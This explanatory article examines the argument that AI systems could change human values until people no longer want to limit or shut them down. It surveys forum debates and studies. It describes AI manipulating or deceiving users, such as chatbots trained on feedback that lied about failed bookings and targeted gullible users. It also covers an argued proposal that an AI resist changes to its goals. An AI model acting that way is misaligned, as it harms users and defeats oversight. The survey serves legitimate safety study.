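# Whether AI could change human values so that people no longer want to resist it

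## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) think that humanity could lose control of it without resisting. In their view, AI systems would change what people care about, and people would then stop wanting to limit the systems or switch them off. The systems could do this through deliberate persuasion or simply by continuing to give people what they want.

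Imagine a country where AI systems schedule the hospitals, mark the schoolwork and draft most of the laws. Parliament can still order any of them shut down, and the engineers still know how to do it. A generation earlier, large majorities wanted strict limits on such systems and would have marched for them. Now a party that campaigns for the same limits wins two percent of the vote. Nobody has threatened the voters or rigged the count. Most of them have talked to an AI system every day since they started school, and the old worry about control no longer seems pressing to them.

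The argument is mainly about the possibility that the systems changed the voters' values through a process the voters would have refused at the start if they had understood it. The case is invented, and nothing in it proves that anything went wrong. The voters may instead have learned from many good years that the systems deserve trust, or they may share their parents' values and be mistaken about how well things are going.

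### Where the argument came from

The idea grew out of technical work on machines that learn what people want. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that any agent that acts on its current values while people are still teaching it new ones has a motive to manipulate the teaching. Armstrong later wrote forum posts about AI systems that alter the people they serve. One of them, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, considers an AI with the task "satisfy human preferences", which could cheat by turning people into fanatics for some easily met goal or into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. In two posts from December 2018, listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index, Wei Dai argued that human values may have flaws like those of machine-learning systems, and that even an AI on its user's side could trigger them. Paul Christiano (2019),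 in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, credited Dai with the worry that some values are easier to talk people into than others, which would give those who hold them an advantage that nobody else could copy. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and that persuasion tools could bring it on early. In 2021 Beth Barnes analysed AI persuasion as a danger in its own right, and guessed that it was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard dangers of misalignment.

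### The six premises

Put together, these writings yield an argument with six premises:

1. Inputs that people did not choose can change their values.
2. AI systems will supply such inputs, by accident or on purpose.
3. The effect can be large and lasting.
4. It can reach the will to resist AI in particular.
5. It can reach enough people, or the right ones.
6. Protections come too late.

The conclusion is that people who could still limit, correct or shut down AI systems will no longer wish to.

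Premise 1 is hard to deny in a weak form, since upbringing, war, advertising and addiction all change what people care about, and nobody chooses all of these. Critics dispute the stronger claim that human values last only under familiar conditions. They argue that people can reason deliberately, notice when an argument has led them to a monstrous conclusion, and stop.

Premise 2's claim about accidental change already has examples, at least for beliefs. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) recounts how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose job in 2022 was to check the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient and went public. Google did not intend to convince him of this, and for that reason the paper defines AI persuasion without requiring intent. However, this example shows only that one man's belief about a machine changed. Critics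 of the premise also doubt that a well-made AI would do such damage, because if it learned its user's values properly, it would learn that the user objects to manipulation.

Premise 3 is the most disputed. Natural selection should have left people with some resistance to strangers who want to change their minds, since those without it would have been easy to exploit. Kokotajlo (2020), who takes the danger seriously, still expected slow progress in persuasion, improving defences and only a moderate shift in the balance between them in *Persuasion Tools*. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have excellent reasons to trust what a very capable AI tells them, and will find it hard to notice the rare occasion when something is off. It therefore rejects the usual picture of a salesman working on a reluctant customer.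 If the post is right, resistance to strangers gives little protection, because people will already trust the AI.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Evidence of persuasion in general does not automatically support it, because someone can change their mind about a tax or a brand of shoes and still be willing to shut down a dangerous machine.

Premise 5 can be met by changing the values of either many people or a few. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, takes the second option and names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, partly because those companies select for people who expect AI to turn out well. Critics of the first option note that rival persuaders pull people in different directions and, as Christiano observed, that a majority that still sees the danger can stop a minority.

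The dispute over premise 6 is about whether defences can keep pace with manipulation. Dai thought attackers had a built-in advantage because it is easy to measure whether a target has accepted the desired view, and therefore easy to train an AI to persuade people of it, whereas a defensive AI must first tell manipulation from useful information. Optimists answer that defences improve along with the tools for manipulation.

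All six premises have to hold, so moderate doubts add up quickly. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent; at 50 percent each, it is below 2 percent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not anyone's estimates. The premises also depend on one another. A small effect may be enough if it reaches a few hundred officials and executives, while an effect on the general public must be larger or last longer to have the same result. Showing that AI cannot control minds would therefore weaken some versions of the argument much more than others.

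### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is a view about how things are. A preference ranks options, and a value is something a person cares about across many choices, often for its own sake. Suppose a voter values self-government. She believes that the AI systems in the ministries carry out parliament's orders faithfully, so she prefers them to the slower human staff. If an audit shows that the systems ignore one order in ten, her belief changes and her preference probably does too. She now wants the systems removed because she still values self-government. But if she no longer cares whether people govern themselves, the audit will not bother her, and evidence that corrects her false beliefs may not restore the value she has lost.

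In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad remark that "human preferences" and "human values" are flexible expressions whose meaning writers on AI often leave to intuition. Burtell and Woodside draw a distinction between opinions and attitudes, taken from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, that helps with reading the evidence. An opinion is a person's usual answer to a specific question, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something, and is closer to what the person will do. Surveys pick up opinions easily, but attitudes matter more for the argument, since a voter who ticks "AI needs stronger limits" may never do anything to support them.

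### Misaligned AI and training on human feedback

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers or users intended. An AI's aims here are the results its behaviour steadily pushes towards, whether or not it is conscious. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes alignment more broadly, as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values and interests. A commercial chatbot that produces the long conversations its developers want is aligned in the narrow sense even if those conversations are bad for its users. It would not be aligned in the broader sense, and the argument covers this kind of system as well.

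People can build a misaligned system without wanting to, and the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots, shows how. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting program can continue almost any document but is not yet a useful assistant. The model then writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such comparisons, a second program, the reward model, learns to score answers. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to push the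 language model towards answers that score well.

The score reflects what raters approved, which can differ from what was true or good for them. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the problem to teachers teaching to the test, since a model can learn to satisfy the letter of its task but not the spirit. Flattery is a familiar result, because an answer that agrees with the rater may score higher than one that corrects them. Approval can also rise because the person giving it has changed. A system has little opportunity to change a rater who spends five minutes on a stranger's question, but much more to change someone who talks to it every evening and whose reactions feed back into its training.

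### What counts as value corruption

Value corruption is a change in what a person cares about, caused by a process the person would have rejected beforehand had they understood it. It can happen without anyone intending it or lying, and the new values need not be worse by an outside standard, because the test is how the person would have judged the process beforehand. Preference shift is a broader term for any change in what a person wants that results from an AI system's actions. People dispute which changes count as corruption, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives one reason, that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

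The words "had they understood it" address a puzzle from Armstrong (2017), *New circumstances, new values?*. Almost everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute chat with someone they disagree with and disapproves of brainwashing. Armstrong asked what happens if an AI can rewrite a person's goals during the chat, so that the chat is also brainwashing. The person agreed to the conversation based on experience with human talkers, none of whom can do this to most people in ten minutes. Their consent is therefore little evidence of whether they would have accepted the process itself. Whether any AI could do this is a separate question, on which Armstrong noted only that people have fallen in love in less time.

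Asking the person afterwards is no better, because people with new values will usually approve of them. Watching how the person then behaves also fails, as Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows with a small calculation. An AI meant to do what a person prefers can either force heroin on them or leave them alone. It begins more than 90 percent sure that the person regards heroin as bad. If strong preferences are worth 2 points and mild ones 1, forcing the drug has an expected value below −1.15 and leaving the person alone has one above 1.15, so the AI does not force it. It then learns that people desperately seek more heroin after a forced dose but mildly avoid it without one.

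The AI assumes that people always act rationally on fixed preferences. The only preference in the model that fits both facts is that the person strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. This makes a forced dose worth 2 and restraint worth 1, so the AI forces the dose. It acts worse because it knows more about human behaviour. No observation could correct the mistake, because every action a person takes is compatible with some sufficiently complicated fixed preference.

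A critic commenting on *Heroin model* pointed out that subtracting 1,000 points from the heroin branch of that preference leaves the predicted human behaviour unchanged, but an AI following the altered preference would hold back. The model therefore does not settle what the AI would do. Armstrong accepted that utilities need some common scale before they can be compared. The objection counts against the forecast that such an AI would go out of its way to make people easier to satisfy. But it strengthens the point about evidence, because it adds another pair of preferences that cannot be told apart by observing behaviour.

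The will to resist is the wish to limit, correct or shut down AI systems, together with the readiness to act on it. A person can lose the readiness but keep the wish, like a voter who still wants limits but would not give up her AI assistant for a week to get them. Acquiescence means not opposing AI control, for whatever reason. The reason could be fear, fatigue, well-earned trust, a false picture of how things are going, or value corruption, and the election in the imagined country would come out the same way in each case.

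## Why human values may fail in unfamiliar situations

The argument's first premise requires more than the fact that upbringing and advertising change people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, gave a reason to expect worse in the December 2018 posts. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason human values should be free of the same weakness. Dai called such flaws in people "human safety problems".

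### How machine-learning systems fail

Distributional shift is a change from the situations in which a system was formed or tested to unfamiliar ones. Suppose engineers train a program to tell dogs from wolves, and nearly every wolf in their photographs is standing on snow. The program can score well just by looking for snow. If it does, testing it on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, but it will misidentify a dog on a ski slope as a wolf.

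An attacker makes an adversarial example by searching for an input on which a system gives a badly wrong answer. A simple classifier might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and answer "dog" if the total is above zero. If someone moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.03. If they move every pixel in the direction that lowers the total, it falls by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. Either way, the picture looks almost the same to a person. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but attackers fool them in a similar way, by calculating which small changes push the answer furthest. A system can therefore cope with random disturbance for years and still fail as soon as something searches for its weak points.

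### Four ways a helpful AI could damage values

An AI could give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral ideas can develop. Dai imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of artificial creatures that seem sentient. The player's gut feelings about games and killing come from a world without such creatures, so they may not be a reliable guide to whether shutting the game down is wrong. Dai added that leaving the game running is not a safe default, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

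An AI could also offer new options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as more addictive versions of video games and social media. One commenter imagined almost everyone spending their lives in an addictive virtual reality. Dai granted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but expected AI to speed up their invention more than it speeds up progress in handling them safely.

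The third danger is that an AI trying to find out what people most like could end up searching for adversarial examples. Suppose a person's judgment wildly overrates one in every million possible ways of life. Someone who considers a hundred options has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across one of these. An AI that goes through ten million on their behalf will find about ten and put them at the top of its list. Dai suspected that many ineffective charities already succeed in a similar way, by appealing to whatever part of the brain judges how much an action helps others.

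Finally, an AI could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because its user asked for them. In a later exchange with Dai, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a loyal AI that could talk its owner into several answers to the same philosophical question while stating only what it believed. When the owner asks about ethics, the AI answers that only minimizing suffering matters. The owner questions it further and learns that by "suffering" it basically means training loss, the number that measures a model's errors during training. The owner then stops asking, for fear of being convinced.

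Only some of these cases are value corruption. The player had no settled value about artificial creatures, and addicts may care about the same things as before but fail to act on them. An owner whom the AI did convert would fit the definition if they would have refused the conversation knowing how it would change them. Bad arguments are also the most direct way to weaken people's will to resist, since the AI could argue that people have no right to switch off a system wiser than they are. It could make that argument in good faith, without wanting to keep control.

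### Whether people fail in the same way

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems. Besides quick intuition, people have slow, explicit reasoning and some sense of what they do and do not know, which should help them notice when something is fooling them. Shah expected intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but did not think the same was obviously true of explicit reasoning. Explicit reasoning has worked well in places very unlike those in which it evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

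This objection is serious because it rests on a long record of success under distributional shift. People are also harder than classifiers to attack by trial and error. An attacker can try a million inputs on a classifier and reset it after each one, but a person remembers earlier attempts and grows suspicious. An AI might get round this by practising on many people, or on a model of one person, so the protection depends on how well tricks carry over from one mind to another.

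Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. A commenter gave the example of a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while people feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong. The commenter concluded that reflection is dangerous and that instinct protects against it. Dai answered that instinct is formed from a narrow range of cases and is unreliable outside it.

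The two checks can also fail together. People often reason towards what they already want to believe, and then both checks err in the same direction. Sometimes people are so confident in one check that it overrides the other. Even someone who notices that the checks conflict may not know what it would be safe to do. Dai thought that these checks often hold against human persuaders but would probably not hold against much stronger optimization, and suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already got past them. But many people heard the same messages and rejected them, so these cases show only that some people's checks can fail, not that a persuader can defeat anyone's.

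Dai asked whether machine-learning researchers had tried having different kinds of systems check each other. Shah knew of some related work. An adversarial example that fools one deep-learning model tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several mostly does not help. Methods that compare a new picture with stored ones tend to be more robust, and some researchers had trained separate programs to detect tampering. A second check is useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. Intuition and reasoning work differently, which is encouraging, but they belong to the same person and often serve the same motives. Shah agreed on balance that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are persuasive but wrong arguments, though the case seemed less clear than for intuition.

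Paul Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by what they would endorse on reflection, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. He doubted that the analogy to machine-learning security added much, because the details of the problem and the available solutions are so different. Dai replied that the analogy had made the problem look larger. Dai had previously expected something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases, but the analogy suggested that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly all around it. If that is right, almost any large change an AI makes to people's world is dangerous, whereas if people merely have bugs, the AI can change a great deal and repair the occasional failure. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the region.

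Christiano called his remaining disagreement with Dai mild, and said it was about how important and tractable different problems are. Others disagreed more sharply. In a later discussion of AI persuasion, one sceptic thought that failure to align AI was about 100 times more likely than persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future. If the risk from misalignment is 10 percent, the risk from persuasion is then about 1 in 1,000. The sceptic had two main reasons. First, they expected that talking to enough people would turn up between 10 and 300 other risks about as plausible as persuasion, which limits how likely any one of them can be. Second, a society that coordinated badly enough for persuasion to ruin it would probably have other fatal problems, so solving persuasion alone would not save it. The sceptic thought neither point applied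 to alignment, which they saw as more of a direct technical challenge. Dai put the ratio of misalignment risk to persuasion risk at between one and five.

### How values could be wrong by their own standard

Another commenter questioned whether the idea made sense, arguing that people can compare a classifier's answer with the dog it mislabels as a wolf, but have nothing to compare a person's values with if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but thought intuitively that values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random results elsewhere. Dai thought it would be a mistake to treat those random results as someone's real values and try to maximize them.

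The commenter objected that every basic value is arbitrary, in the sense that no further reason supports it. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone who persuaded them to prefer one would be changing their beliefs about the situations, not their values. Dai then revised the account, suggesting that values may apply to people's mental models of the world, and that in a sufficiently alien situation people may fail to build a model, leaving nothing to evaluate. If so, adversarial examples could exist for the model-building too. Dai's reply partly concedes the commenter's point, because if people picture a situation wrongly, they have a false belief, which better information could in principle correct.

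A third commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, nobody can solve the problem, and that if they can, their complete values are sound and an AI that models them accurately will avoid those failures too. This reasoning overlooks the time people may need to recognize a failure. Someone may act on an argument the first evening and see through it only after a month of discussion with friends. Value corruption can also be defined without an outside standard.

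A well-made AI might learn that its user objects to being corrupted and try to avoid it, but Dai pointed out that many users have never considered the danger, and under some designs an AI would share their lack of concern. Even an AI that tries to avoid corrupting its user will face choices that only the user can settle, and asking about them may itself corrupt the user. If it doesn't ask, it may be unable to decide, or may choose poor options because they seem safe.

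### Why deferring to humans may not be enough

Many proposals for safe AI rely on human correction. A corrigible AI does not interfere when the people in charge try to modify it or shut it down. This makes human judgment the last safeguard, and a corrigible AI amplifies the effects of any flaws in that judgment. Dai therefore thought that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe, and that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

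A discussion under Dai's post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* shows how hard this is to avoid. One commenter argued that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after people had built a very capable AI, provided it was corrigible. But the commenter conceded that even if the developers gave the AI the right answers, public pressure could force them to use its corrigibility to replace those answers with wrong ones.

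Deference still guards against errors in the AI, which may be worse than human errors, because people can stop a corrigible system that does something terrible before it does more. One defender of corrigibility imagined developers training a chatbot never to write erotica. A far more capable AI generalizes the lesson, decides that human sexuality is immoral and forcibly removes it from people. If the AI were corrigible, people would have a chance to intervene. Christiano saw no inherent conflict between corrigibility and safety, because designers can choose whom the AI defers to. If real people are a poor choice, the AI could defer to an idealized version of them.

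### Idealized humans

Dai had proposed something similar in 2018, using whole-brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains. The emulated people would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, protected from sudden changes and from manipulation by powerful outsiders. The AI's final goal would be defined by the values this group would settle on after long reflection. Because simulating the group would at first take far too much computing power, the designers would give the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the group's conclusions and stop relying on actual people.

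Shah at first trusted real people more than idealized emulations of them, because real people know their circumstances firsthand. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Emulations living in comfort might never learn what he did. Christiano replied that idealized people could choose any experience they believed would improve their views. Dai added that, unlike real people, they would not have to face unfamiliar experiences before they were ready. Shah then withdrew the objection.

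The emulated people might also conclude that they live in a simulation and act differently because of it, or they might look after their own interests instead of those of the people outside. If the emulations are inaccurate, they may make worse decisions than the originals would. They also keep every human weakness, since their only protection is their environment.

Dai wanted the AI to protect itself from actual people even before they showed signs of corruption, because they might become corrupt in ways it could not yet detect. It should therefore resist any attempt to change its final goal. But people could not easily tell such an AI from a misaligned one that refuses correction, and if the designers had described the idealized group wrongly, nobody could correct the mistake. The plan would protect the future from people who have lost the will to resist AI, but it would also make any human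 resistance ineffective.

Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AI systems out of these weaknesses, and thought the systems would learn caution from these supervisors. Dai objected that so much power would probably corrupt the supervisors, and that it would be hard to design training that reliably prevented this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the idea.

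### Dai's restatements in 2025 and 2026

Dai still makes the argument from distributional shift. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list from November 2025, includes it along with manipulation, the influence of status games on morality, and the possibility that power granted by AI "corrupts (or reveals)". If power reveals what a ruler wanted all along, that does not count as value corruption, although the result may be just as bad.

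*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that such dangers might go unaddressed because they are obscure. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but obscure problems will not stop them. Work on well-understood problems could therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the obscure ones. A commenter doubted that even obvious problems stop anyone, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler.

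The newer writings focus more on philosophy. Dai warned in 2018 that an AI can obey its user and still speed up the wrong kind of progress. For example, if several countries had obedient AIs that were much better at designing nuclear weapons than at anything else, the world would become more dangerous even if everyone preferred to have no such weapons. In recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai applied this to moral reasoning. AI training depends on huge amounts of data or on feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has little of either. AI systems may therefore become better at convincing people of philosophical claims than at finding out which are true, and could even set the field back. Dai saw early signs of this in reports of chatbots persuading people that their own bad ideas are good. The same comments also include a reason for hope, which is that AI might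 speed up philosophy more than science because philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments, as science often does.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* argued that defending people against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai judged from similar fields that this could take several decades or more, and so favours a long pause in AI development. One reply was that no pause of useful length will happen. Another was that even decades may be too short for problems that people have worked on for centuries. A critic elsewhere doubted that people would accept a solution, since many would judge it by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, asked whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions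 would be enough.

Dai returned to deference in December 2025 in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, which argues that because philosophers have not settled what values are, a competent thinker should be unsure too, and so an AI that thinks competently cannot be certain that serving human wishes is right. Training it to be certain may distort its reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. A corrigible AI would also often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. A commenter suggested dividing the work, so that some systems research philosophy, others plan on behalf of people, and simple tools follow instructions. This might remove the conflict within a single system, but the people who receive the research would still have to tell good arguments from ones that are merely persuasive.

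## How optimizing for what people want can change what they want

A company can train an AI system to satisfy its users by rewarding it whenever they show signs of satisfaction. The system can then increase its reward by getting better at giving people what they want, or by changing people so that they want something easier to give. Training reinforces whichever behavior raises the reward.

A system can learn to change what people want only if its actions can affect their wants, the change increases its reward overall, and training discovers how to cause it. Theorists have mostly studied when such a change would increase reward. Experiments can test whether systems discover how to cause it and whether real people actually change.

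### Armstrong's easiest goal

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong described what the instruction "satisfy human preferences" might mean for a machine. Out of all the goals a person could have, the AI earns credit for pursuing any that the person agrees to. This works as intended if the AI has no influence over the person's agreement. Otherwise, its best plan is to find the goal on which it can score highest and get the person to agree to it.

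Which goal scores highest can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose an owner wants to cure diseases, and the AI could earn 8 points from cures or 10 from collecting stamps. An AI that cannot influence its owner works on cures whether or not the points for cures are doubled. An AI that can influence its owner would make them want to collect stamps instead, but not if cures were worth 16 points. Armstrong hoped to use this difference to test for manipulation. If a seemingly harmless change to the AI's scoring alters what the person ends up wanting, the AI is probably shaping the person.

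Armstrong then found a case where the test fails. The AI would produce yes-men under almost any scoring, because yes-men are useful whatever the designers reward. This is a problem because yes-men are also the people least likely to resist. Armstrong considered defining a person's preferences as what they would have wanted without the AI's interference, but saw no fully clear way to work that out.

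### Scoring by current, initial or final values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally. It starts with the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. At each step, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function R scores the step. The AI tries to maximize the total score over H steps.

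In the standard version, the reward function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues added a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both s and θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. θ can therefore change without the person's values changing, for example when they learn something or cheer up.

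The model keeps θ beside the state of the world and not inside it. A designer could fold the two together, but would still have to decide which version of the person should judge each step. There are three obvious choices:

- **Current values:** the person judges each step by the values they hold at that step. The total is the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt is their cognitive state at step t.
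- **Initial values:** the person as they were at the start judges every step, so θ0 replaces θt throughout.
- **Final values:** the person as they are at the end judges every step, so θH replaces θt.

Developers already do something similar to all three. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos in a feed, typically counts clicks as they happen, so if it plans ahead, it scores by current values. Developers who learn a user's preferences once and then train a system on them for a long time score by initial values. Asking raters to judge an answer after they have read it comes closest to scoring by final values, because the answer may already have influenced them.

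In an invented example with ten steps, an assistant serves a woman who wants people to keep control over AI. Respecting that wish takes effort and slows the assistant down, so she rates each step 0.6, for a total of 6.0. The assistant could instead spend the first step soothing her worries. She rates that step 0.4, but she then stops caring about control and rates each of the remaining nine steps 0.9, for a total of 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. By her original values, each of those nine steps is worth 0.1, so the total is 0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.3.

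| Whose values set the score | Respect her wish | Soothe her first |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Final | 6.0 | At least 8.1 |
| Initial | 6.0 | 1.3 |

The final-values figure for soothing is a minimum because the example does not include the contented woman's rating of the first step in hindsight. Even if she rates it zero, the other nine steps total 8.1. Soothing her is therefore better by both her current and final values, and worse only by her initial values.

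As in the heroin example, ratings are comparable only if they share a scale, so the totals do not prove that soothing makes her better off. The incentive remains, because a system trained on clicks or ratings adds them up whether or not they share a scale.

### Why changing the time horizon does not solve it

One possible remedy is to stop the system from planning far ahead. In the example, when scored by current values, soothing gets 0.4 and the alternative 0.6 over one step, but soothing gets 1.3 and the alternative 1.2 over two. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people who have two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after adopting the second. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run than the original person ever could, then scoring by current values rewards the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

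Planning only one step ahead can also cause problems. A system that does this keeps choosing clickbait because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. Even within a single step, a system can be rewarded for manipulating users if it is scored by the values they end up with. In one of the paper's examples, Bob hates conspiracy theories until his feed turns him into a believer. He would have rated the conversion −100 beforehand, but he rates it 100 afterward.

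### When initial values fail

Scoring by initial values protects the woman in the invented example only because she wanted control when the scoring began. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system scores highest by keeping him one and pulling him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again every year may not help, since he may repeat the ones the system has preserved. Similarly, if someone starts out trusting AI and later finds good reasons to want limits on it, their assistant would work to restore the old trust.

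Optimizing for a person's initial values can even lead them away from those values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step −10.

The paper also describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad it did and wants it to do so again. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

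In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) trace this to the fact that economists and AI developers usually represent preferences as rankings. A ranking records what a person chooses but leaves out the reasons, which a test for value corruption needs. Without them, it cannot distinguish a change of mind that the person would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure or manipulation. They propose richer descriptions of values that include reasons, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

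Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one close to Armstrong's idea of using the values the person would have developed without the AI. Each objective either rewarded some influence that people would probably reject or was so cautious that the AI could often do nothing. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. In Bob's and Diana's cases, no action meets that condition. The researchers were still somewhat hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

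### A simulated recommender

Before the formal model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with a simulated feed and simulated users, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste was a direction, like a compass bearing, and nearly all of them started at around 130 degrees. At every step the recommender offered a selection of items and the user picked one, partly at random. Users' tastes then drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers took this rule from an economic model of how people choose their preferences.

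Users whose tastes pointed close to either of two directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users' tastes into one region. The other did the same to a lesser degree, which confirms that planning over a short horizon doesn't remove the influence.

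The long-run system scored 7.49 by the tastes users had at each moment, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But it scored −0.08 by the tastes users had at the start, compared with 1.99, so the system with higher engagement was worth about nothing by users' original tastes. The team also estimated how tastes would have developed under a feed of random items, and the long-run system did worse by that standard too, scoring −1.09 against 2.01. When the researchers added a penalty for changing users' tastes, the long-run system's score by current tastes fell to 5.28, but its score by initial tastes rose to 6.21.

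The researchers said they had chosen a setup in which the incentive would be visible. Their simulated users could change, changed users were more profitable, and the system had enough training to learn this. The result makes it credible that ordinary training will exploit such an opportunity, but the simulation doesn't show how often real feeds offer one.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

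Two years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would learn similar behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used these ratings to make approved answers more likely, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

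The conversations came from about 128,000 starting situations of four kinds. In the first, therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful habits and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In the second, users asked it to book travel with a tool that failed, but did not see the error. In the third, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

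Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky choices, and agreed with even extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore gave most users a background suggesting independence and had them reward sound advice. The rest seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and still rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage these habits, while advising everyone else properly. It did this even when no user was described as gullible.

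Such targeting is hard to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and in the 2 percent version the difference disappeared. Mixing safety examples into training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

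The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. But it suggests that reading a model's explanations would not reliably expose the problem.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers thought their ratings were plausible only for certain minorities of users. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, because training on longer ones was unstable. More importantly, most of the simulated users did not change. The model identified those who already had a weakness and catered to it. It came closest to changing what users wanted with the undecided ones, whom it made much more likely to take the harmful step. But the researchers called that setup unrealistic,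 because it assumed that users would enjoy the harmful choice and give higher ratings afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to target its influence, but weak evidence that this influence changes people's values.

### Work since 2025

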